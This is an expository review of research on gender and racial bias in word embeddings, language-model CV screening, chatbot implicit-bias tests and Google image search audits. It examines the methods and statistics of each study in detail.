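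About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In the original vectors, where negative numbers are male, the average gender component is −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, and the two groups overlap heavily. The neutral words alone average −0.159 and −0.148, so the remaining 5% must average roughly −0.30 in men's biographies and +0.05 in women's. Averaging in the neutral words normally hides most of this difference. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of the neutral words to zero and keeps *he* and *she* apart. This makes each person's gender easier for the network to detect, and it can learn that *she* makes *surgeon* less likely.

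The better method removes the gender direction from every word and gives *he* and *she* the same vector. This does no harm here because sorting people by occupation doesn't require distinguishing the two words. Removing the direction without merging such pairs gave a gap of 0.103, larger than with no debiasing, presumably because *he* and *she* also differ in other directions.

Even with the better method, three-quarters of the original gap remained. The classifier still predicted gender correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 54% for always choosing the more common gender. Deleting the gendered words from the text reduced the gap just as much, but lowered accuracy slightly more.

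### Association scores and unfair errors

Most debiasing papers don't test an application. They report a lower score on a test such as WEAT and assume that programs using the vectors will become fairer too. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked that assumption across hundreds of trained models.

The researchers used word2vec and fastText vectors for two downstream tasks. One was coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program might wrongly link *she* to the nurse in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where they compared performance on abuse aimed at different groups.

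To get embeddings with a wide range of WEAT scores, the researchers made some more biased and others less biased. In one method, they removed up to 5% of the training text, either stereotyped sentences or sentences that went against the stereotype. In the other, they moved selected words closer together or further apart after training. They then checked whether WEAT scores correlated with gaps in precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

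For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall correlation. For recall, the correlation was positive when the researchers adjusted the vectors and negative when they changed the text, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for hate speech against women or against migrants.

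Even before debiasing, the direction of the bias depended on which program produced the embeddings. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower, although both sets of vectors came from tweets.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing, the 2016 algorithm. They left it out because it doesn't change which words cluster together, and they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications. Their results are therefore evidence against using WEAT to judge progress, but only indirect evidence about hard debiasing.

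One objection is that the WEAT word lists measured different associations from those the applications relied on. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech. This is plausible because a coreference program can directly use the similarity between *she* and *nurse*, but it is less clear how that similarity would affect a hate speech detector.

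The match was imperfect even for coreference. With a WEAT score of zero, the program's F1 scores on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences still differed by about 0.1. F1 measures accuracy by combining precision and recall, and runs from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar dependence on the test data for language models. One internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but the correlation almost disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when they calculated the internal measure on another dataset. So association scores can predict bias in an application, but only if researchers tailor them to it, and testing the application directly may be as easy.

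### Pretrained models learn stereotypes twice

With a static embedding, a developer can edit the vector for *nurse* once, and every program that uses the embedding gets the change. A contextual model calculates a new vector for the word in each sentence, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, so there is no fixed vector to edit. Developers also usually fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of their own task. This changes the weights and can restore an association that someone removed earlier.

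Steed, Panda and colleagues tested how much the earlier removal matters (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to recognise occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They had deleted the pronouns from the biographies, so the model could infer gender only from other clues, such as the word *mother*.

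Before fine-tuning, they subtracted a bias subspace from the model's vectors, much as hard debiasing does, and varied the strength of the subtraction up to 50 times the standard setting. This reduced the pretrained model's association between pronouns and occupations but barely changed the fine-tuned classifier. At every strength, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose pronouns were *he* and *him* as one whose pronouns were *she* and *her*. Across occupations, the classifier's bias at the maximum strength had a correlation of 0.96 with its bias without debiasing.

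A model trained on the biographies from random weights, without pretraining, also learned much the same disparities. In a regression, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A change in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one debiasing produced for *nurse* was associated with only a 0.5% change in that relative rate.

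Simple fixes to the fine-tuning data also failed. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed. For the toxicity task, they removed mentions of words such as *gay* from the fine-tuning comments. The pretrained model still classified the single word *gay* as toxic, probably because its pretraining data included web text that used the word as an insult. A model without pretraining lost the bias when the researchers removed every mention, but a few mentions were enough to bring it back.

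Pretraining and fine-tuning data come from the same culture and contain many of the same stereotypes, so a model can still learn a stereotype from one after it has been removed from the other. This may also explain why debiasing helped more in the 2019 biography experiment, where the vectors stayed fixed and removing gender from them worked about as well as deleting the gendered words. Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns before they tried debiasing, so much of that gain was no longer available.

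When and how bias is reduced may also matter. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model on one task with a penalty for biased behaviour, then on another task without the penalty. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the second task. Unlike subtracting a direction from word vectors, this method trains the model to do a task in a less biased way.

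### Ranking CVs by their similarity to a job

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) built a system similar to the search engine in the 2016 example, with a job advertisement as the query and CVs as the documents. An embedding model turns each text into a single contextual vector, and the program ranks the CVs by cosine similarity to the advertisement.

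Researchers used 554 real CVs, 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and three high-scoring embedding models, all based on the language model Mistral-7B. At the top of each CV they put a first name typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women, followed by the surname Williams. Each group had 20 first names. They selected the top 10% of CVs for each job and tested whether the groups appeared equally often. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison involved 27 tests.

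| Groups compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |

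The result for Black men is stark, but the gender results are hard to reconcile. Men did better overall, yet women did better more often than men among both White and Black names. Wilson and Caliskan observe that biases at the intersection of race and gender aren't the sum of the two separate biases. That doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the 51.9% figure deserves caution.

The tests also overstate how much independent evidence there is. For teachers, pairing each of 20 CVs with 80 names makes 1,600 documents, and the program selects 160 of them for each job. Many of those are the same few CVs with different names, but the statistical test treats each as a separate document. The 27 tests also use the same names and closely related models.

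Name frequency matters here, as it did for WEAT. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the names of Black men, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When the White names were equally common, the result reversed, and the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original result therefore isn't good evidence that the models associate Black applicants with being less qualified. It would still be a problem for applicants if an employer used this system, because the names on real CVs also differ in how common they are.

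Shorter documents produced more disparities. When a CV contained only a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase favoured women. A name presumably influences a document's vector more when there is less other text.

An October 2026 audit shows how easily a comparison of vectors can mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) examined six embedding models of a kind used to match people with jobs. The main measure was the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in the same profession, with lower similarity counting as more bias. The first analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, and found a difference of only 0.0046 between two models to be highly statistically significant. The pairs weren't independent, because each biography appeared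 in thousands of them, so Yadav switched to comparing one score for each of the 28 professions.

On the corrected test, one kind of fine-tuning, knowledge distillation, still lowered the similarity, from 0.776 to 0.599. (Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's output.) Yet the similarity between men and women isn't enough to measure the difference between them. If $\bar m$ and $\bar f$ are the average vectors for men and women, the squared distance between the groups is

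$$\|\bar m-\bar f\|^2=\bar m\cdot\bar m+\bar f\cdot\bar f-2\,\bar m\cdot\bar f$$

The audit measures only the final product, $\bar m\cdot\bar f$, which can fall because the model has spread all the biographies further apart, including those of people of the same gender. When Yadav centred the vectors or removed their main directions, the effect of distillation was unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, on stereotyped sentences, gave the original finding some support, but only in some categories. The abstract's statement that distillation "significantly increases measured bias" is therefore true for this measure, but it is much less certain that distillation increases bias in hiring.

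### Chatbots that pass the obvious tests

Companies now train chatbots to avoid stereotyped answers, and many answer direct questions about bias well. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 ambiguous questions that it could answer only by relying on a stereotype. In 98% of cases, it correctly replied that there wasn't enough information.

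The researchers then used two indirect tests on eight models, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The first adapts the IAT. The model receives a mixed list of words and has to write one of two names or groups next to each. For *girl* and *boy* with school subjects, the score is

$$\frac{\text{arts words given to }girl}{\text{all words given to }girl}+\frac{\text{science words given to }boy}{\text{all words given to }boy}-1$$

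In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to *girl*, five of them in the arts or humanities, and seven to *boy*, five of them in science. The score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When GPT-4 sorted eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between *white* and *black*, it assigned all the pleasant words to *white* and all the unpleasant ones to *black*, for the maximum score of 1.

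In the second test, the models made decisions. For example, a model wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate and recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. Across the eight models, each test showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the decisions were less biased than the word associations.

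Both tests force a choice, which can turn a slight preference into a completely one-sided answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, it was less biased, and 91% of its answers supported female students studying science. Forced choices still matter, because employers often have to choose between candidates.

Bai and colleagues also report that the word-sorting test predicts GPT-4's decisions better than embeddings do. A 1-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But the comparison favoured their test. GPT-4 did the word sorting and made the decision in the same conversation, so it may simply have been consistent with its earlier answer. The embeddings came from a different OpenAI model, which had no part in the decision.

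These models are from 2023 and early 2024. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some implicit biases shrink when models reason before answering. The direction of hiring bias has also changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of 14 language models as CV screeners, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants, and favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. No model from 2024 or later favoured men. Each of these newer models either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points.

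The two sets of results may be compatible. In their hiring example, Bai and colleagues asked which of two candidates should get which job. A model could favour women as applicants and still steer them towards secretarial work. If so, a test of word associations could be wrong even about the direction of a hiring bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the same general point about language models in its title.

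### CVs that ChatGPT wrote and then marked

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied the stereotype that women are younger than men, which direct questions about gender could easily miss. They found that women look younger than men in online pictures, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. In June 2024, they tested whether ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, also portrayed women as younger.

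Researchers had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. Most requests included one of 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, chosen to be similar in popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with 0.92 years less experience and graduation dates 1.3 years more recent. The age difference also appeared when the researchers gave no name and left the applicant's gender to ChatGPT.

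ChatGPT then gave each CV a score out of 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, so older men did best, although young women scored higher than young men. The effects were small. After accounting for occupation and name, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, so an age difference of 1.6 years changed the score by less than a tenth of a point. Men gained about another 0.04 points a year, or an extra 1.2 points over 30 years. That could still change the order of CVs with nearly equal scores.

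The writing experiment is the stronger of the two, because the requests differed only in the name. In the scoring experiment, the CVs also differed, so ChatGPT may have rated older men higher partly because it had given them better careers. Scoring the same CVs under male and female names would separate bias in the scoring from differences in the CVs. Guilbeault and colleagues show that a model can introduce bias before anyone asks it to judge an applicant, which an employer who audited only the scoring step would miss. In a summary of the study, Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters.

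### When to debias the vectors and when to test the decision

Debiasing vectors is most likely to help when a program uses them without further training, the text contains explicit gender words, and gender is irrelevant to the task. In that case, developers should remove gender from *he* and *she* as well as from the neutral words. The original version of hard debiasing leaves gender in words like *he* and *she*, which makes it a poor choice for sorting CVs but the better one for a program that has to identify a queen as a woman.

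If the program will learn from new examples, it makes more sense to reduce bias during that training. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine text-embedding models, including two from OpenAI, and found substantial gender information in all of them. Deleting gendered words didn't remove all of it. The researchers then trained the scoring program alongside a classifier trained to predict gender, and penalised the program when the classifier was right. This consistently improved fairness on the original biographies. It was less reliable against the subtler clues left after gendered words were deleted, where it helped with some embedding models but not others.

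The decision still needs to be tested with either approach. A good test would put different names on the same CV and compare the results. Equally common names would help find the cause of any difference, while names with realistic frequencies would help estimate the effect on applicants. The test should also include a CV with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one chatbot gave an underqualified CV a lower score when it had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White applicant. Comparing only those groups could have missed this effect.

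Swapping names also misses bias that comes from the rest of the CV. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words such as *cared* and *volunteered*, while men more often used *repaired* and *competed*, and these differences correlated with who got hired. To detect this bias, an auditor has to compare how often the program rejects qualified women and qualified men, using real CVs from people whose qualifications are known.

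Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that few laws require audits of hiring systems for discrimination. New York City has such a law, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk.

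## What audits of image search have found about gender and race

Nobody outside Google can inspect the model that ranks its image results, so researchers audit the output. They enter a query, save the top results, have people or software label who appears in them, and compare the counts with a baseline. Most audits have used occupations as queries because US employment figures provide a baseline for gender and, less easily, for race.

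### Forty-five occupations in July 2013

Kay and colleagues started with the 535 occupations listed in US employment statistics. They dropped those with no obvious search term, such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers", and those with separate words for men and women, such as *tailor* and *seamstress*. For each of the remaining 96, they downloaded the top 100 Google image results between 26 and 29 July 2013. Three crowd workers labelled the people in each image as women, men, children or of unknown gender, and the researchers used the majority label.

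More than half of the 96 occupations were unusable. Searches for *dishwasher* mostly returned machines, and searches for *baker* returned people with the surname Baker. Pictures for *hairdresser* tended to include a client, and those for *firefighter* included so many dark silhouettes that the labellers often couldn't agree. The 45 remaining occupations had much the same mix of gender and ethnicity as the full list, but they probably include few jobs done face to face with clients.

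Write *p* for the share of women in an occupation and *q* for their share of its pictures. Kay and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

When half the workers in a job are women, the last term is zero, so the share of women in the pictures depends only on *a*. Its value was −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.45 to −0.07), so women were significantly under-represented. For an evenly split job, the formula gives 43.5% women in the pictures, with an interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. The researchers round this up to about 45%.

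The evidence that the pictures exaggerate an occupation's existing majority is weaker. Kay and colleagues compared the curve above with a second one that uses the log odds of *p* in place of *p* − ½. They argue that only the first can represent exaggeration. It fitted better, but the one-sided p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would give 0.12.

The comparison is also a poor test of exaggeration, because the second curve can represent exaggeration too. If its slope were 1.5 and its intercept zero, a job with 75% men would have 84% men in its pictures. The test shows which shape fits better, but the slope of the second curve would have been a more direct measure of exaggeration.

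If both tendencies are real, they add up in mostly male occupations, so image results would overstate the share of men. In mostly female occupations they roughly cancel, so the results would show about the right share of women.

According to a 2015 University of Washington news release, women were 11% of the people in image results for *CEO* but 27% of US chief executives. They were 25% of the people in results for *author* but 56% of US authors, and 64% of those in results for *telemarketer* but 50% of US telemarketers. Only the *CEO* results exaggerated an existing majority. The *author* results reversed the majority, and telemarketing had none to exaggerate. For nearly half the jobs, including engineer and pharmacist, women's share of the results was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce, and Kay said, "I was actually surprised at how good the image search results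 were."

In the second study, crowd workers rated the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women for each occupation on eight adjectives. The more common a person's gender was in the occupation, the higher the picture scored on *professional*, *competent* and *trustworthy*, and the lower on *inappropriate* and *provocative*. Kay and colleagues call the differences slight, and they can't say whether the pictures or the raters caused them. The sexualised pictures of women in construction would deserve poor ratings, but raters may also have marked down ordinary photographs of people whose gender they didn't expect in the job.

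### Pew's 105 jobs

Five years later, Lam, Broderick and colleagues (2018), in *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, repeated the exercise for the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation. They searched Google between July and September 2018 and kept 105 jobs for which most pictures showed someone doing the work. Software estimated the gender of everyone in more than 10,000 pictures.

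Men made up 60% of the people in the pictures and 54% of the people in the jobs. These two averages aren't quite comparable, because the workforce figure appears to give more weight to jobs with many workers, while each search contributes a similar number of pictures. Comparing the shares job by job avoids this problem. Women's share of the pictures was below their share of the workforce in 57% of jobs and above it in 42%. The shortfall averaged 33 percentage points in the ten jobs where it was largest and 12 in the other 50 jobs with a shortfall.

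On exaggeration, the Pew audit points the other way from the 2013 one. By the workforce figures, 38% of the jobs were at least 80% male or at least 80% female. Only 21% of the searches were that lopsided:

| Job | Women in results | Women in workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 9% | 2% |
| Machinist | 11% | 5% |
| Truck driver | 15% | 6% |
| Announcer | 12% | 23% |
| General manager | 15% | 34% |

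Mistakes by the software could explain why the first three rows look like the opposite of a stereotype. The software agreed with human coders 88% of the time when the researchers checked it on 996 pictures from the actual results. Suppose it misjudged 12% of men and 12% of women. Without a correction, a page showing only men would register as 12% women, which is more than the figure for plumbers. A page would need to be nearly 90% male to register as 80% male, so the count would miss many lopsided pages.

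The same mistakes would make the overall surplus of men look smaller than it is, since a measured share of 60% would correspond to a true share of about 63%. Bystanders could add further error, because the software counted everyone in a picture, such as a customer standing next to a plumber. The finding that women are somewhat under-represented therefore holds despite these errors, but the finding that search results are less segregated than jobs may not. Together, the two audits do not establish that image search generally exaggerates stereotypes.

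Lam and colleagues also found that, on average, the first man on the page appeared at position 2.0 and the first woman at 3.7. Much of this gap arises because there are fewer women. In a randomly ordered page of 100 single portraits, the first of 40 women would appear at about position 2.5 on average, and the first of 10 women at about position 9. The researchers also measured the average position of all pictures of women, which isn't skewed by their number, and women still tended to appear lower on the page.

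A companion audit by Lam and colleagues covered 18 countries and 12 languages. Women made up 84% of the people in Japanese results for *nurse* and 19% of those in Hindi results for *professor*. The researchers couldn't obtain comparable workforce figures for every country, so they don't say whether these results under-represent anyone. In languages with gendered job titles, they searched for the masculine form when it was also the generic one, such as the Spanish *cocinero* (cook). This may have brought up more men, though many people would type the same form.

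### Which chief executives?

The best-known result in this research is that image searches for chief executives show too few women. Pew's figures were almost the same as those from 2013, with women at 10% of the pictures and 28% of the occupation. But Lam and colleagues mention in a footnote that women ran only 4.8% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The same page of results can therefore receive three different verdicts:

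| Baseline | Women in baseline | Women in results (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few |
| All US chief executives | 28% | 18 points too few |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 4.8% | 5 points too many |

The argument for the middle row is that the query doesn't mention company size, and most chief executives don't run giant corporations. The last row can be defended because people may use *CEO* mainly for the heads of large companies, who are also the ones newspapers photograph. This second argument applies only to pictures of real executives. If a page consists largely of stock photographs, photographers or agencies chose models to represent the job, and the makeup of the Fortune 500 didn't require them to choose men.

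An auditor could partly settle whether the search engine skewed its selection from the available pictures by sorting the results into real executives and models, and comparing each group with its own baseline. Until then, it is fair to say that women are under-represented among chief executives in image search relative to the occupation, but this is weak evidence that the engine skewed the selection. Google has since said that it fixed the problem, although a different University of Washington team found the fix only partial.

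### Counting race

The audits above counted only gender. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) added race, comparing Google's results for common occupations with the US workforce of 2020. In an occupation where half the workers were women, women made up 42% of the people pictured. In an occupation where 22% of workers were people of colour, the same as their share of the whole workforce, they made up 16% of the people pictured. The 42% figure for women is within the confidence interval from 2013, and Metaxa and colleagues report little improvement since then.

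Whether women or people of colour were more under-represented depends on how the gap is measured. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings by saying that White people were even more over-represented than men. In percentage points, men were more over-represented, exceeding their expected share by eight points while White people exceeded theirs by six. But people of colour fell further short in proportion to their expected share. They were six points below an expected 22%, a shortfall of 27%, while women were eight points below an expected 50%, a shortfall of 16%.

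The 22% figure depends on who is counted as non-White. US employment statistics record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a baseline that uses race alone counts many Hispanic workers as White. In census figures that treat Hispanic people as a separate group, non-White people make up about 41% of the population. That figure covers the whole population, not just the workforce, but the difference shows how much the definition matters. A single figure for people of colour can also hide opposite errors, with one group over-represented and another nearly absent.

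Some of the most offensive image search results don't involve under-representation. In 2016, a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned mugshots, while a similar search for white teenagers returned mostly cheerful pictures. Counting faces by race can't reveal this kind of bias when the query names a race, because every teenager pictured could have been Black, as requested, and the results would still have associated Black teenagers with crime. *Algorithms of Oppression*, a 2018 book by Safiya Umoja Noble, documents many other queries for which Google returned racist, sexist or stereotyped results.

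Google replied that its results were "a reflection of content from across the web", including how often different kinds of pictures appear and how people describe them. In effect, Google was using the pictures available online as its baseline. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) accepts that one could make this argument, but responds that the results could influence people's beliefs even if society is at fault.

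Individual cases can't show how common such results are, because people tend to publicise the worst ones. Audits that vary the query systematically give better evidence. Gleason and colleagues describe one in which researchers searched Bing for a *person* with various qualities. Men were over-represented for words such as *competent* and *decisive*, and women for words that suggest warmth. In another audit, researchers searched six engines for migrants and found that the results over-represented non-White people and under-represented women. The racial skew is the opposite of the one found for occupations, but both could come from the same stereotype of professionals as White and migrants as non-White.

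### From 45 occupations to 3,495 categories

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) reported a far larger audit in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They used all 3,495 social categories in WordNet, a database of English words. The categories include occupations such as *physicist* and roles such as *neighbour*. In August 2020 they used servers in New York to collect the top 100 Google images for each category, with new accounts so that search history could not affect the results. Software cropped the faces, and three crowd workers judged the gender of each one. Searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto gave similar results.

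The researchers express gender on a scale from −1, for only women, to 1, for only men. A score *s* corresponds to a male share of

$$\frac{1+s}{2}$$

Across the 685 occupations matched to official US figures for 2019, men made up on average 57.5% of the people in the pictures and 54% of the workforce (scores of 0.15 and 0.08). The difference is highly statistically significant, but 3.5 percentage points is a small gap given that the paper's abstract calls the under-representation of women "substantially worse" in images than in census data.

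The four occupational audits agree fairly well:

| Audit | Who judged gender | Women in results | Women in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Crowd workers | 43.5% | 50% |
| Lam and colleagues | Software | 40% | 46% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | Crowd workers | 42% | 50% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Crowd workers | 42.5% | 46% |

The first and third rows are estimates for an evenly split occupation, and the others are averages over all the occupations studied, so the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But in every row, Google's results showed women somewhat less often than the workforce figures would predict, despite differences in years, occupations and labelling methods.

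### Are pictures more biased than text?

Guilbeault and colleagues also claim that gender bias is stronger in pictures than in text. They measured bias in text using the same Google News word vectors as the 2016 debiasing study. They compared each category's average distance from *woman*, *her*, *she*, *female* and *girl* with its average distance from the male counterparts of those words. Over the 2,986 categories that had a vector, the average score was 0.03 in text and 0.14 in pictures, which they describe as a male bias more than four times as strong.

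These numbers are on different scales. The raw text scores ran from −0.42, for *chairwoman*, to 0.33, for *guy*. To make them comparable with the pictures, the researchers scaled the female and male scores separately so that they reached −1 and 1. A raw score of 0.10 became about 0.30, while −0.10 became about −0.24. This made the text look slightly more male and narrowed its gap with the pictures, so the unequal scaling didn't create the result.

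The bigger difficulty is that the ends of the two scales mean different things. An occupation scores −1 in pictures if everyone shown is a woman, but in text only if its vector leans as far towards women as *chairwoman*, a word that is female by definition. An ordinary occupation can easily reach the end of the picture scale but hardly ever the end of the text scale, so its picture score will usually look more extreme. The stretching of the text scores also depends on a single word at each end. If the most male category had scored 0.25 instead of 0.33, every male text score would have been about a third larger.

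The meaning of a zero score is also uncertain. In images it means equal numbers of men and women, but an equal distance from male and female words in text may not correspond to equal numbers of workers. The researchers found that the average occupation was neutral in text (0.00) and therefore less male than the workforce (0.08). That comparison treats a difference in distance as a share of people, the same problem Garg and colleagues faced when they compared word vectors with employment.

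Guilbeault and colleagues checked other ways of rescaling, several other embeddings and newer news text, and their conclusion held. Most of those checks still put embedding distances and head counts on one scale. Their experiment on viewers is a better check. Annotators recorded whether the pictures and descriptions that people had found online showed a man, a woman or neither, and the pictures specified gender much more often than the descriptions. The sentence "the doctor administered the test" leaves out the doctor's gender, while a photograph of the doctor normally gives some impression of it. The experiment supports the conclusion that pictures specify gender more often than text, but the figure of "four times" is mostly a product of the scales.

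They also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected to belong to each category. On average, the pictures were 0.025 more male than people expected, while the text was 0.084 less male. The first comparison suggests that the pictures are close to what Americans already expect to see, but it is also weak evidence because it compares a share of faces with a position on a slider.

### Younger women, older men

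Image search results can misrepresent women's ages even when they show the right number of women. The 2025 study by Guilbeault and colleagues reused the Google pictures and had people sort the faces into seven age groups. Women appeared 0.37 of an age group younger than men in ordinary searches such as *doctor*, and 0.29 younger in searches that named a gender, such as *female doctor*. These figures don't convert easily into years because the groups differ in width, with one covering ages 18 to 24 and another 35 to 54.

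In sets of celebrity photographs, women were on average 5.35 years younger than men in Google Images, 6.5 years younger on the film website IMDb and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Biographies and dated photographs show that the women on IMDb were actually younger, and didn't just look younger because of make-up or flattering pictures. But the film industry may employ younger women, in which case the celebrity pictures would accurately reflect a biased industry.

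The researchers compared pictures for 867 occupational categories with the census, but only by industry, because the census data don't give age and gender together for each occupation. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but younger in the pictures. The pictures also reversed the census pattern in production and service work. This is better evidence of distortion than the celebrity gap, although each industry contains many jobs, and the people in Google's pictures may be spread across them differently from the workers.

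The age gap is only weakly related to an occupation's prestige and pay, though the researchers emphasise that it is larger in prestigious and well-paid occupations. The gap's correlation with people's ratings of an occupation's status was 0.08, and its correlation with median earnings was 0.11, so status and pay each account for about 1% or less of the variation in the gap.

### What people actually search for

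Researchers chose the queries in all these audits. Gleason and colleagues instead recorded what people typed, using a browser extension that collected Google and Bing image searches from 643 US residents between August and December 2020. Of 54,070 different queries, 1,481 (under 3%) were open-ended searches for people, such as *tuxedo* or *stretching*. The share stays below 5% even when it includes the queries that the researchers excluded because they returned sexual pictures or named a gender or race. Most of the other queries were for things other than people, or for particular people such as Taylor Swift.

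Fashion made up more than 30% of the open-ended queries, followed by art, children and sport. Researchers who study only occupations therefore miss much of what users see, and their figures shouldn't be taken to represent image search as a whole. A rare query can still matter, since someone choosing a picture for a textbook may search for *engineer* once and show the result to thousands of pupils.

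In August 2022 the researchers collected the results and had crowd workers label the people in the top 15 pictures for 220 of the queries. They gave more weight to pictures in positions that attract more clicks. Men and women appeared about equally often on both engines. Women made up an estimated 19% to 48% of the people in sports pictures and 46% to 83% in fashion pictures, but with at most 20 queries in each category, none of the differences from an equal split was statistically clear. So the shortage of women in occupational results doesn't seem to extend to everyday searches, at least on average.

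Skin colour was much less balanced. The workers used the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest skin) to 10 (darkest). The most common rating on both engines was 2, and 63% to 69% of Google's pictures and 67% to 72% of Bing's were rated 3 or lower. In every category of query, skin ratings were significantly lighter than the middle of the scale.

The middle of the scale is a questionable baseline, however. Gleason and colleagues used 5.5 because they knew of no figures for the US population on the Monk scale. Search results that exactly matched a mostly White population would probably still average below 5.5. The workers also agreed less about skin tone than about gender or age, and those with lighter skin tended to give lighter ratings. The results clearly contain mostly light-skinned people, but we can't tell from the study how far their share of the results exceeds their share of the population.

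Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word *Black* in a search for people. Participants sometimes refined a search in steps, for example from *fall outfits* to *fall outfits for women* to *fall outfits for black women*. Gleason and colleagues suggest that some users have to add such words to get results that represent them. Others may add them because they want a particular kind of picture, as when a man types *men*.

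The main comparison leaves out queries that name a race or gender, so it would have missed the 2016 mugshots. It also leaves out sexual pictures, which the researchers removed to protect the labellers. Both exclusions are reasonable for a study of who appears by default, but they remove many of the searches where the worst portrayals are likely to turn up.

### Parliaments, and the most recent evidence

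Parliaments offer an unusually good baseline because anyone can look up how many of their members are women. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched Google for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries. Each query combined the chamber's name with the word for "person" in the country's main language, as in "senate person", because words such as *politician* have a gender in many languages. Software labelled the people in the first 75 pictures.

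Women made up 29.2% of the people in image search results for lower or single chambers and 28.1% in results for upper chambers. These shares are far below half but slightly above the 26.7% of parliamentary seats that women hold worldwide. Women were significantly under-represented relative to their seats in the results for 20 chambers and over-represented in those for 21. The rest, including the US House of Representatives, showed no clear difference. In the results for the US Senate, the share of women was 5.8 percentage points below their share of seats.

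The researchers conclude that Google on average accurately mirrors the make-up of parliaments. The averages support this, but individual countries fit less well. For lower chambers, the correlation between women's share of seats and their share of the pictures was 0.38, so seats explain only about 14% of the variation. In a second audit of 11 countries, each extra percentage point of women in parliament was associated with only half a point more in the pictures. Results with that slope tend to underrepresent women in parliaments that have many and overrepresent them in those that have few. Labelling mistakes, as in Pew's audit, can flatten differences in this way, as can pictures of visitors, staff or former members.

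*Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches before the Swiss federal elections of 2023. Women were 42.5% of the candidates on the official lists, but their share of the pictures was a few percentage points lower. Searches specifically for women candidates returned as many men as women, which is a problem of relevance as well as representation.

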